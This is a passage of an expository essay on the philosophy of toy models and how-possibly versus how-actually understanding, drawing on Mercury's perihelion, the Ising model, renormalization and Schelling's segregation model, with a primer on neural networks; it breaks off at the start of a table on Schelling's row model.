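# Toy models in science and in machine learning: how-possibly and how-actually understanding

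## What toy models are and two kinds of understanding they may give

A toy model is an extremely simple and strongly idealized model of some phenomenon. For example, physicists calculate a planet's orbit as if the planet and the Sun were alone in space, and ecologists describe the rise and fall of predator and prey populations with the two equations of the Lotka–Volterra model. Nearly every science uses toy models, and students often learn them before more realistic ones.

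Toy models pose a philosophical puzzle. Most theories of explanation require whatever does the explaining to be at least approximately true, but a toy model contains assumptions that its builders know to be false. Good predictions would be another reason to keep a false model, but toy models usually predict poorly too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) raise the sceptical worry that these models may be no more than "mathematized science fiction". They answer that toy models give scientists two kinds of understanding. Some toy models show how a phenomenon actually comes about, while others show only how it could.

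### The marks of a toy model

According to Reutlinger and colleagues, a toy model has three features. It is extremely simple, representing only a few of the causes or other explanatory factors behind the phenomenon. It is strongly idealized. And it has a target, the real system or phenomenon the model is about. Having a target distinguishes toy models from, for example, models of data, such as the smooth curve an astronomer draws through corrected observations of a planet.

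There is no sharp boundary between toy models and other models, because simplicity and idealization are matters of degree. The two also vary independently. A climate model is complex because it represents many causes, yet it may contain assumptions that are far from true, and a model with only two variables may be fairly accurate. The clear cases of toy models are both extremely simple and extremely idealized.

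An idealization is an assumption that the modeller knows to be false of the target. Philosophers distinguish two kinds. An Aristotelian idealization leaves something out, as when a physicist models a pendulum without its colour and, usually, without the air around it. A Galilean idealization distorts something that stays in the model, as when economists assume that agents are perfectly rational or physicists let the number of molecules in a gas go to infinity. Many models contain both. For example, an astronomer may ignore nearly everything about the planets except their motion and then treat each planet as a perfect sphere.

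Whether an omission is a falsehood depends on what the modeller omits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think an abstraction contains no falsehood, because it only leaves out part of the target. That seems right about the pendulum's colour but wrong about the air, since calculating without air resistance amounts to assuming that nothing slows the pendulum down. The puzzle about toy models comes from omitting factors that, like air resistance, affect the target.

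Luczak (2017), in *Talk about toy models*, rejects the requirement of a target and argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. His main case is the Kac ring, a model from statistical mechanics in which balls move around a circle and change colour whenever they pass a marked point. Physicists can use it to see how a system with reversible rules comes to look irreversible, and for that purpose it need not stand for any particular gas. The dispute is partly about the term "toy model", but it is also substantive, because it makes sense to ask whether a model shows how a target's behaviour actually arises, or merely how it could arise, only if someone has proposed it as a model of that target.

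### Models with and without a theory behind them

The distinction between two sorts of toy model depends on a second meaning of "model", used in logic and in the philosophy of science. In this sense, a model of a theory is a structure in which the theory's laws hold. A framework theory, such as Newtonian mechanics or quantum mechanics, consists of general laws and a mathematical apparatus, and by itself it describes no particular system. Scientists build a model of it by adding specific assumptions, for example about how many bodies there are, how heavy they are and which forces act between them.

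A toy model can therefore be a model of both a phenomenon and a theory. Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed framework theory, at least for the domain in question. Their standard example is a model of the Sun with one planet, embedded in Newtonian mechanics. In biology, they suggest Ronald Fisher's model of why many species produce equal numbers of males and females, with Darwinian evolutionary theory as the framework.

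An autonomous toy model is not a model of any well-confirmed framework theory. The usual example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a checkerboard move when too few of their neighbours are like them. A model may use mathematics from a confirmed theory and still be autonomous. Econophysicists have described the exchange of money with equations like those for colliding gas molecules, but the evidence for statistical mechanics comes from gases and other physical systems and does not support claims about trade.

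Some cases fall between the two. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the force that binds them, is well confirmed but extremely hard to solve at low energies, where physicists have to rely on large computer simulations. The MIT bag model replaces all this with a hard sphere in which quarks move freely, keeping one central feature of the theory, that quarks do not escape, and dropping the rest. The theory inspired the bag model, and physicists justify the model with an informal account of how the two are connected. But the theory's laws do not hold in the bag model, so it is not a model of quantum chromodynamics in the logical sense. Reutlinger and colleagues classify it as autonomous and leave open which kind of understanding it gives, so their conclusions about autonomous toy models concern those with no such connection to a theory.

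### How-possibly explanation

The idea of explaining how something is possible came into this debate from the philosophy of history. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. Carl Hempel was the best-known defender of this view, called the covering-law model. Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, objected that historians often explain an event without showing that it had to happen.

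Dray's example comes from a baseball broadcast. The announcer describes a long fly ball heading for a spot high on the fence, then reports that the centre fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot see how he did it. In fact, the fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. This explanation removes the listeners' reason for thinking the catch impossible, and Dray considers it a complete answer to their question, although it cites no law about fielders and no motive for the catch. He called this explaining how-possibly, and contrasted it with explaining why-necessarily, which shows that the event had to occur.

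Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, accepted the observation but gave it less importance. He replied that a how-possibly question arises from what a particular person believes, and that the answer has to correct or add to those beliefs. He called this dependence on the person asking a pragmatic aspect of explanation, and did not think it revealed a rival logic of explanation. In his example, a friend says that a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch. To explain how this was possible, it may be enough to point out that some metals, such as Wood's alloy, melt at that temperature. To explain what actually happened, one must also establish that this spoon was made of Wood's alloy, which requires examining the spoon.

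Philosophers of biology later made the role of evidence explicit. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, describes the influential account of Robert Brandon, for whom how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in how much evidence supports them. Brandon listed what biologists would need for an ideally complete explanation of a trait as an adaptation:

- evidence that selection acted on the trait;
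- an ecological reason for that selection;
- evidence that the trait is heritable;
- information about the structure of the population;
- information about which version of the trait came first.

A biologist who has only some of these can say how the trait might have evolved. On this view, a how-possibly explanation is an incomplete how-actually explanation that more evidence of the right sort would complete.

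Pearson thinks this is true of some cases but not others. An abstract model in population genetics may be meant only to show that a certain pattern is consistent with certain assumptions, and Patrick Forber has argued that such a model is complete once it has shown this. Pearson adds cases in which scientists want to know whether a whole style of explanation suits a subject. The nineteenth-century embryologist Wilhelm His built crude physical models of animal development, and Pearson thinks their value was in showing that mechanical explanation was a sensible approach to embryos. Missing evidence about any particular embryo would not make that answer incomplete.

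In the debate on toy models, "how-possibly explanation" has a somewhat different meaning from Dray's. Reutlinger and colleagues define a how-actually explanation as one whose explanatory assumptions are true or approximately true, and a how-possibly explanation as one that refers to merely possible factors, such as a mechanism that could have produced the phenomenon. By this standard, the ladder is part of a how-actually explanation, since the fielder did climb it. A toy model can still serve Dray's purpose by rebutting the presumption that some pattern could not arise without a particular cause, even if nobody knows what produced the pattern in any real case.

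Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, writes a how-actually explanation as "p because q", where p is the phenomenon and q is what explains it. This is true only if p and q are both the case and p is the case because of q. A how-possibly explanation has the form ◇(p because q), where the diamond means "it is possible that". For example, researchers have proposed that Neanderthals disappeared because of competition with modern humans, and also that they disappeared because of changes in their environment. Both can be correct as how-possibly explanations. There is only one how-actually explanation, though it may combine several factors.

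The notation also shows that a how-possibly explanation can be wrong, because its claim about what is possible is false if q could not have brought about p. The strength of that claim depends on the sense of "possible". It is easier to show that a cause is consistent with the laws of nature than to show that it could have operated in a particular city in a particular decade.

### From explanation to understanding

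Understanding, unlike an explanation, requires someone who understands. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whose account Reutlinger and colleagues take as their starting point, tie understanding to theories that scientists find intelligible. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see in broad outline what it implies without doing the exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows the kinetic theory of gases can tell at once that heating a gas in a closed container makes its molecules move faster on average. Intelligibility is not enough, since astrology is intelligible to astrologers. The theory must also meet ordinary scientific standards, such as accuracy and consistency.

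Reutlinger and colleagues find that this account shares three conditions with many others. There must be a scientific explanation of the phenomenon, the scientist must have mental access to that explanation, and what does the explaining must be true or approximately true. The third condition, called the veridicality condition, comes from theories of explanation. Hempel required true laws and true statements of the initial conditions, and defenders of causal theories require a true account of the causes. Toy models appear to violate the veridicality condition.

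On Michael Strevens's "simple view", a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He treats grasping as a basic relation between mind and world and does not define it. Reutlinger and colleagues accept that philosophers may leave it undefined, but they expect cognitive scientists to explain more about it. Grasping a toy model may mean picturing how the target behaves, or having a mental model of it that one can run in imagination.

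Because understanding requires grasping a model, a more realistic model can give less understanding. The sociologist Peter Hedström simulated youth unemployment in the Stockholm area between 1993 and 1997. His model had 87,924 agents, whose ages, family circumstances and employment histories came from demographic data. An agent's chance of finding work depended partly on how many of its neighbours were unemployed. The simulation is much closer to the truth than a checkerboard model, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp it. If they are right, it can't give understanding, however accurate it is. This verdict is strict, since a researcher could learn how such a simulation behaves by changing one assumption at a time. Still, scientists who replace a simple model with a realistic one may find the new model harder to grasp.

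Reutlinger and colleagues revise Strevens's definition in two main ways. They make understanding relative to a discipline, because a model that an ecologist grasps at once may mean nothing to a physicist. They also allow for both kinds of explanation. The result is their refined simple view. Let S be a scientist with expert knowledge of a discipline C, let P be a phenomenon and let M be a model. Then S understands P through M, in the context of C, if and only if at least one of these clauses holds:

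1. *How-actually understanding:* M supplies a how-actually explanation of P, and S grasps M.
2. *How-possibly understanding:* M supplies a how-possibly explanation of P, and S grasps M.

Both kinds of understanding require the same grasp of the model. A scientist may find a toy model perfectly clear and foresee everything it will do, but that is no evidence that the model represents the real causes. Whether it does depends on how the model relates to its target.

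### Justifying an idealization

A model with false assumptions can still meet the veridicality condition if those assumptions can be read in a way that makes the model true, or close enough to true, of its target. Reutlinger and colleagues consider three such readings.

*McMullin's strategy*, which goes back to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, treats an idealization as a false assumption that makes the mathematics manageable and that scientists can later replace with a more accurate one. The model counts as approximately true, and the framework theory guides this replacement, called de-idealization.

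Strevens defends a version of *minimalism* in which an idealization is literally false but conveys the true information that the idealized factor makes no difference to the phenomenon.

Nancy Cartwright and Andreas Hüttemann defend *dispositionalism*, the view that an idealized model isolates a tendency of its target. On this view, the model accurately describes how the target would behave without disturbing causes, even though such causes are often present.

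Reutlinger and colleagues argue that an embedded toy model gives how-actually understanding to a scientist who grasps it, provided that its framework theory supplies a way to interpret and justify its idealizations, and that this justification is compatible with the veridicality condition. Being embedded is not enough without such a justification. They also argue that some autonomous toy models give only how-possibly understanding. This does not imply that all of them are limited in this way, a point that Verreault-Julien also stresses.

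Each reading requires something that a framework theory can supply. For McMullin's strategy, scientists need to know what to put in place of the false assumption, as an astronomer using Newtonian mechanics knows exactly how to add another planet. Minimalism requires grounds for believing that the neglected factor is irrelevant, and a confirmed theory can often supply them. Dispositionalism requires a rule for combining the tendency with whatever disturbs it. Builders of autonomous models usually lack such a rule, but physicists have one for falling bodies. Near the Earth's surface, bodies tend to fall with an acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared. A leaf falls much more slowly, but physicists know how gravity and air resistance combine, so the tendency still helps to explain what the leaf does.

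This argument has exceptions. A framework theory is an unusually good source of justification, but it is not the only one. Researchers may find direct evidence that a factor is irrelevant without deriving it from any theory, and they can make an autonomous model more realistic by adjusting it to data. Embedded models also have distortions that cannot always be removed. According to philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, removing some distortions would destroy the model.

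James Nguyen disputes the pessimistic half of the thesis. According to Verreault-Julien, Nguyen thinks scientists should translate a toy model's result into a cautious claim, that the target is susceptible to a certain behaviour, rather than apply the result to the world literally. Such a claim can be true even when other causes interfere, and Nguyen concludes that several well-known autonomous toy models plausibly give how-actually explanations. Verreault-Julien accepts the translation but rejects the conclusion, because a toy model may truly describe a tendency of its target while something else produced the phenomenon. In his notation, p (the phenomenon occurred) and q (the target has the tendency) are both true, but "p because q" is false. For example, a drinking glass is fragile, but if it melts in a fire, its fragility does not explain its destruction.

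This seems the better account of where the difficulty lies. It means that a how-actually explanation requires a true reading of the idealizations, but it also requires showing that the factor in the model was at work in the case at hand, which reinterpreting the model cannot do.

Other philosophers reject the veridicality condition itself. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* that science depends on "felicitous falsehoods", which help people understand because they are false in useful ways. The ideal gas does not exist, yet it displays relations between pressure, volume and temperature that real gases share. De Regt now also denies that understanding requires true theories, partly because physicists still use Newtonian gravity to understand tides and orbits, though they know it is false. If Elgin and de Regt are right, a toy model may give genuine understanding without any of the three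 justifications. Their position changes what counts as understanding, but not the evidence needed to find out whether the cause in a model is the cause in the world.

How-possibly understanding has its own uses. It answers questions about possibility, such as whether a pattern can arise without a cause once thought necessary. It often gives researchers a first model to refine into more accurate ones, and it helps students learn a technique on an easy case.

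### Terms from machine learning

Researchers in machine learning build toy models too, and their targets are usually artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. It turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another list, such as a score for each object the picture might show. The calculation proceeds in layers. A simple layer computes

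h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of numbers (a matrix) that multiplies it, b is a list of numbers added to the result, and f is a fixed function applied to each entry. A common choice of f replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer then takes h as its input. The function f is essential, because without it any stack of layers would amount to a single layer.

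The numbers in W and b are the network's weights, or parameters, which stay fixed after training. The numbers in h are activations, and they change with every input.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. The researcher picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and a computer then adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The standard method is gradient descent. If θ stands for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss, each step replaces θ with

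θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands or millions of times. The outcome is a set of weights that does the task, with no accompanying description of the method by which it does it.

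A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually follows. Most large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and each layer adds something to these vectors. Part of a typical layer works on each token's vector separately, with calculations like the one above. The other part consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions.

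An attention head first uses some of the network's weight matrices to compute a query vector qᵢ for each position i, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for each position j. The match between qᵢ and kⱼ determines how much position i attends to position j. In a language model of this kind, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The head converts the matches into positive numbers aᵢⱼ that add up to one for each i, and position i then receives the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over all the available j. In the sentence "The keys that Anna lost were on the table", a head at the word "lost" might attend strongly to "keys" and so carry forward the information that the next verb should be plural.

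Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations a trained network carries out. Its researchers can examine and manipulate what they study more fully than an astronomer or a sociologist can, because they can read every weight, record every activation, change any of them and run the network again. But they don't know what these numbers do together, and a large language model has billions of weights. Many researchers therefore begin with a network of one or two layers, or with artificial data whose structure they have chosen.

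## The Sun with one planet, and the Ising model

In physics, a framework theory can justify the false assumptions of embedded toy models in different ways. Astronomers can start with the model of the Sun with one planet and add what it leaves out, one thing at a time. The Ising model leaves out nearly everything about real magnets, and physicists justify it by showing that most of these details don't affect some kinds of behaviour.

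### From Newton's laws to an ellipse

The Sun-plus-one-planet model has two point masses and one force, gravity, which is inversely proportional to the square of the distance r between them. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) derives the orbit by treating the Sun as fixed.

Gravity pulls the planet straight towards the Sun, so it cannot change the planet's angular momentum. The planet therefore stays in one plane, and the quantity L = r² dφ/dt is constant, where φ is the planet's angle around the Sun. This makes it possible to replace time with φ in Newton's law of motion. If u stands for 1/r, the law becomes

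d²u/dφ² + u = GM/L²

where G is the gravitational constant and M the Sun's mass. A weight bobbing on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The solution is that u oscillates around the value GM/L², and in terms of the distance r this means

r = p/(1 + e cos φ), with p = L²/GM.

For a planet with too little energy to escape, e is between 0 and 1, and the curve is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Mercury has an e of about 0.206, and its distance from the Sun varies between 46.0 and 69.8 million kilometres. The planet's mass has dropped out, so a heavier planet with the same starting position and velocity would follow the same path.

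In this model, u completes exactly one oscillation in each revolution, so the planet's closest point to the Sun, called the perihelion, never moves.

### Putting the other planets back

The model omits the other planets, all the moons, the Sun's slight flattening and every force except gravity. It also holds the Sun still, although Jupiter's pull moves the Sun by a little more than one solar radius. Reutlinger and colleagues justify these idealizations with McMullin's strategy, which treats them as simplifications that scientists can later replace.

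Newtonian mechanics contributes to this justification partly by letting physicists estimate how false an assumption is before they replace it. Jupiter, the heaviest planet, has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, and even at its closest it pulls on the Earth with less than 1/15,000 of the Sun's force. This is a reason to call the model approximately true of the Earth's orbit.

The theory also supplies the replacement, because the same law of gravitation applies to every pair of bodies. Berche and Medina put the outer planets back by spreading the mass of each one evenly around its orbit, like a ring. This is reasonable over long periods, in which Mercury and the other planet pass through all their relative positions. The ring pulls Mercury slightly outwards, so that u no longer completes exactly one oscillation per revolution, and the perihelion turns. To a first approximation, it turns in each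 revolution by

Δφ = (3π/2)(m/M)(p/R)³ radians

where m is the other planet's mass and R the radius of its orbit. For Jupiter, m/M is 1/1047 and p/R is about 0.071. Mercury completes about 415 revolutions in a century, which makes the total about 140 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.)

More detailed calculations give 154 arcseconds for Jupiter, so the ring does well. It does worse for Venus, which is much closer to Mercury. The formula gives 120 arcseconds, the next term in the approximation raises this to 169, and the detailed value is 278. The ring is itself an idealization, but physicists can see why it fails for Venus and how to improve on it. Berche and Medina reproduce the detailed figures of the astronomer G. M. Clemence:

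| Planet | Turning of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) |
|---|---|
| Venus | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Earth | 90.0 |
| Saturn | 7.3 |
| Mars | 2.5 |
| Uranus | 0.1 |
| Neptune | 0.04 |

These add up to about 531.5 arcseconds, and a more recent table in *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* (2022) gives 532.3. Astronomers on Earth observe about 5,600 arcseconds of motion a century, but about 5,026 of these come from the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. Subtracting both contributions leaves about 43 arcseconds that no known body accounts for.

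### The remaining 43 arcseconds

When a prediction fails like this, either the model leaves something out or the theory is wrong. Astronomers had faced the same choice over Uranus, which strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, assumed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. Johann Galle then found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

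In 1859 Le Verrier announced that Mercury's perihelion was also moving too fast. Astronomers again looked for an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but they never found it. Asaph Hall proposed changing the law of gravitation instead. If the force weakens as 1/rⁿ, with n equal to 2.00000016 rather than 2, the law predicts Mercury's orbit correctly but not the orbits of other planets.

Einstein derived the correct value from general relativity in 1915, when, according to *Tests of General Relativity* (2017), astronomers put the discrepancy at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. In his theory, the Sun alone turns a planet's perihelion in each revolution by

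6πGM/(c²p) radians

where c is the speed of light. This comes to 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury and only 3.8 for the Earth. General relativity thus removed the discrepancy without spoiling the agreement for the other planets, as *Was Einstein Right?* (2014) points out.

Adding more Newtonian detail could not have done this. A framework theory can guide de-idealization only within the domain where it is accurate. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for Mercury's orbit for coarser purposes, but not at a precision of 43 arcseconds a century. The formula gives a tiny correction because GM/c² is about 1.5 kilometres for the Sun, while p is about 55 million kilometres for Mercury.

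Whether the toy model gives how-actually understanding therefore depends on the phenomenon. It explains why Mercury's orbit is nearly an ellipse, and Newtonian mechanics justifies the model well enough for that. It cannot explain why the perihelion shifts, because the perihelion is fixed in the model.

### Spins on a line and on a grid

Iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. Such an abrupt change in a material's behaviour is called a phase transition. In 1920 the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of magnets, and his student Ernst Ising published the first results about it in 1925. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (Duminil-Copin, 2022) tells the model's history.

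The model is a regular lattice with a tiny magnet, or spin, at every site. Each spin σ has only two possible values, +1 (up) and −1 (down). The energy of an arrangement is

E = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − h Σ σᵢ

where the first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites and the second over all sites. The positive number J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours, and h represents a magnetic field from outside. Two neighbours contribute −J if they point the same way and +J if they don't, so with no outside field the energy is lowest when all the spins are parallel.

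Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its parts. It assigns an arrangement with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in units of energy. At low temperatures the ordered arrangements are much more probable than any others. At high temperatures energy matters less, and the system is likely to be disordered because there are so many more disordered arrangements.

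Ising solved the model for spins on a line. If all the spins point up and then every spin to the right of some site flips, only one pair of neighbours points in opposite directions. This raises the energy by 2J, however many spins flip. But a line of N spins has about N places for such a break, and for large N this makes breaks likely despite the added energy, at any temperature above zero. A long line therefore breaks up into stretches of up and down spins, with no overall magnetisation and no phase transition.

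Ising suspected that the same was true in two and three dimensions, and concluded that the model did not explain magnetism. Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that he was wrong. On a square grid, flipping a patch of spins creates a boundary around it, and a boundary of length k adds 2Jk to the energy. The probability of any particular boundary is at most exp(−2Jk/T), while the number of boundaries of that length around a given site grows roughly as 4ᵏ. At a low enough temperature, the probability shrinks with k faster than the number of boundaries grows, so large patches are very rare and most spins keep pointing the same way.

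Hans Kramers and Gregory Wannier located the temperature of the transition in 1941, assuming that there was only one, and Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 confirmed it:

T = 2J/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269 J

This result shows, without any comparison with a real magnet, that forces between neighboring atoms alone can possibly line up a whole material, provided that the material has more than one dimension. However, the model described iron poorly. It treats atoms as classical objects with two positions, and a few years after Ising's paper Werner Heisenberg introduced a quantum model that was much more successful. In 1944, Onsager thought the Ising model was poor for magnets but fairly good for alloys of two metals.

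### Why fluids and magnets share their exponents

The model owes its importance to what happens close to the transition. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the magnetisation m follows a power law,

m ∝ (T_c − T)^β

where β is a critical exponent. Physicists define several such exponents. Another one, ν, describes how the correlation length grows as the temperature approaches T_c. The correlation length is roughly the size of the largest patches in which the spins vary together, and at T_c it becomes infinite.

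An older approach, mean-field theory, gives a β of exactly 0.5. It replaces the neighbours of each spin with the average over the whole magnet. If each spin has z neighbours, then m must satisfy m = tanh(zJm/T), and for small m this makes m proportional to the square root of T_c − T, which gives the exponent. But neighbours are often far from the average, especially near T_c, where whole patches fluctuate together. On the square grid, mean-field theory puts the transition at 4J, while Onsager's solution puts it at 2.269J and gives a β of 1/8.

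In three dimensions β is about 0.326. It follows from two other exponents, ν and η, through β = ν(1 + η)/2, where η describes how correlations weaken with distance at T_c. *Solving the 3d Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap II* (2014) lists earlier values of 0.6304 for ν and 0.0335 for η. In *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) calculated three of the model's exponents to about one part in a thousand and found very good agreement with several other methods, including computer simulations.

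A fluid has a critical temperature too, above which there is no difference between liquid and vapour. Just below it, the difference between their densities follows the same kind of power law as the magnetisation. The Ising model becomes a crude model of a fluid if we divide space into cells and read "up" as "occupied by a molecule" and "down" as "empty". Physics Today (1977) reports measured exponents near those of the Ising model, even though the model is so crude, and shows measurements for five fluids (helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water) falling on a single curve after a change of scale. For mixtures of two liquids, which separate at a critical temperature of their own, experiments in the 1970s gave a β of about 0.34, slightly above the calculated range of 0.325 to 0.327. Later measurements moved closer to that range.

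The difference from mean-field theory is easy to measure. When a fluid comes a hundred times closer to its critical temperature, the difference in density shrinks by a factor of about 4.5 if the exponent is 0.326, but by a factor of 10 if it is the mean-field value of 0.5.

Physicists call this agreement between dissimilar systems universality, and systems with the same exponents form a universality class. For example, according to Kadanoff's *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014), the Ising model, a magnetic solid, and the transition between liquid and gas all behave alike near their critical points. This applies to magnets whose atoms point along a single axis. In iron the atomic magnets can point in almost any direction, so physicists place it in a different class. The Ising model, which Lenz devised for magnets like iron, therefore gives better exponents for carbon dioxide than for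 iron.

### How the renormalization group works

Leo Kadanoff proposed an explanation of universality in 1966. Take a three-dimensional lattice at its critical temperature and divide it into cubes of three by three by three spins. Replace each cube with a single spin, which points up if most of the cube's spins do, and down otherwise. Then shrink the lattice so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.

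The new lattice shows the same large-scale pattern at a third of the size. The coupling between neighbouring spins has changed, and there may now be weak couplings between more distant spins. Repeating the procedure changes the couplings again, until they reach a fixed point, a set of values that further repetition leaves unchanged. Lattices that start with different couplings can reach the same fixed point, and those that do belong to the same universality class.

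Kadanoff's idea did not include a general way to calculate how the couplings change. He recalls that for six years nobody could finish the work, until Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation, which he called the renormalization group.

The calculation shows which features of a system affect its critical exponents. Near the fixed point of the three-dimensional Ising model, any departure from the critical temperature grows by a factor of about 5.7 with each repetition, so after five repetitions it is about 6,000 times as large. Couplings to more distant neighbours, and other details that respect the symmetry between up and down, shrink instead. Even the slowest to shrink falls to about 1/81 of its original size after five repetitions. The critical exponents depend only on the rates of growth at the fixed point, so these details don't affect them. The exponents do depend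 on the number of dimensions, whether the forces have a short range, and the kind of order that appears, which here is a choice between two alternatives, such as up or down, or dense or thin.

Minimalism, the view that an idealization marks a factor as making no difference, is most convincing in cases like this one. The model's false assumptions about water molecules are harmless because physicists have independent theoretical and experimental grounds for thinking that the molecules' shape does not affect the exponents. But this justification covers only some phenomena. The molecules' shape strongly affects the temperature at which water reaches its critical point, and the model's value of 2.269J is no guide to that temperature.

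### Whether minimal models explain without resembling

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) draw a more radical conclusion from universality. They argue that a minimal model, which is a caricature that keeps very little of the physics, explains because there is an account of why the details that distinguish one system from another are irrelevant. They deny that it explains because it shares certain features with its target, such as the same causes, although most accounts of explanation imply that models explain this way.

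Their main example is a model of a fluid in which particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. Averaged over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as in a real liquid, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls, even though real molecules do not move on a grid. Batterman and Rice argue that a list of common features does not explain why those features are necessary for the behaviour, why all the other details are irrelevant, or why such different systems share them. They argue that a renormalization procedure does explain this, by placing the grid model and real fluids in one universality class.

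*On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange 2015) raises three objections. First, if a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should also explain the model, but scientists never explain in that direction. Second, belonging to the class seems to be just another common feature, so the account may reduce to the view it opposes. Third, an explanation can be complete without explaining its own premises. For example, a physicist who explains a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry does not also have to explain why the symmetry exists.

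McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, defends Batterman and Rice by distinguishing two things one might want to explain. Lange looks for a relation between a model and one particular fluid, whereas Batterman and Rice want to explain why a whole class of different systems behave alike. In their explanation the model is just another member of that class, so the question of which member explains which does not arise. McKenna grants that belonging to the class is in some sense a common feature, but denies that citing it explains anything without the mathematics behind it. For the same reason, he thinks the further questions must be answered, because until physicists know why the details are irrelevant, the resemblance between the grid and a real fluid might be a coincidence.

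This answers the objection about direction, but on McKenna's reading it leaves the minimal model by itself explaining nothing about any particular fluid, because the renormalization argument provides the explanation. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, doubts that the renormalization argument can do this. Povich argues that the renormalization group cannot answer Batterman and Rice's three questions by itself, and that a minimal model can explain without the answers.

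Lange's point about common features seems right for the Ising model. The model and a real fluid share the features that matter: three dimensions, short-range forces and a choice between two alternatives. Iron lacks one of these, and the model gives the wrong exponents for iron. Batterman and Rice are also right that nobody could tell from the resemblance alone that these few features were enough. Minimalism accommodates both points, since it requires a model to be true about the features that make a difference and requires evidence that the other features don't.

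### Whether the Ising model is embedded

Reutlinger and colleagues list the Ising model as an embedded toy model and name quantum mechanics as its framework theory. Statistical mechanics seems a better candidate, because its laws govern the model's probabilities, whereas Ising simply assumed the model's energy formula.

They also leave open a more general question, whether models of phase transitions in thermodynamics count as embedded. The answer depends on whether thermodynamics, the older theory of heat that describes matter without reference to atoms, reduces to statistical mechanics, and philosophers disagree about that.

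Thermodynamics treats a phase transition as a perfectly sharp break. In statistical mechanics, the properties of a finite number of spins come from a finite sum of smooth functions of the temperature, which is also smooth. The Ising model therefore has a true phase transition only if its lattice is infinite, but every real magnet is finite. If the infinite lattice is indispensable, physicists cannot remove this idealization the way astronomers can remove the one-planet idealization by adding another planet.

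They can, however, estimate how much difference it makes. A finite lattice differs noticeably from an infinite one only when the correlation length reaches the size of the sample. A crystal one centimetre across is about 30 million atoms wide. With the three-dimensional value of ν, the correlation length reaches that width only when the temperature is within about a trillionth of its critical value, closer than any experiment can hold it. For everything physicists measure, the infinite lattice is therefore an approximation with a known and tiny error, like ignoring Jupiter when calculating the Earth's orbit. The doubt remains for anyone who defines a phase transition as a perfectly sharp break, since no finite magnet undergoes one by that definition.

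## Schelling's segregation model and a model of random money exchange

Like the Ising model, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has units of two kinds on a grid, and each unit responds only to its neighbours. But physicists can calculate how much error the Ising model's infinite lattice introduces, whereas social scientists have no confirmed theory of cities that they could use to calculate how far Schelling's checkerboard differs from a real city such as Chicago. A well-known model of random money exchange also has no confirmed theory behind it, although physicists built it with the mathematics of gases.

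### Schelling's rules

*Behavioral and Topological Heterogeneities in Network Versions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (Deter and Sayama, 2024) traces models of this kind to James Sakoda and credits Schelling with popularizing them. In Schelling's 1971 version, agents of two kinds, such as black and white residents, start at random places on a checkerboard with some empty squares. An agent has up to eight neighbours, on the squares that touch its own. It is content if at least 30% of them are of its own kind, which means at least three if it has all eight. Discontented agents take turns moving to empty squares where they would be content, until nobody wants to move.

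Schelling's first version needed only paper and pencil. According to American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation*, it used a row of plus signs and zeros instead of agents on a board. A row of eight is enough to show the process. Suppose that a symbol is content if at least a third of the symbols directly beside it are the same as it is. A symbol with two neighbours then needs one match, and a symbol at the end of the row needs its only neighbour to match. The leftmost discontented symbol always moves first. It goes to the nearest place where it would be content, and the others shift to make room.

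| Move | Row after the move |
|---|---|
| Starting position | + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 |
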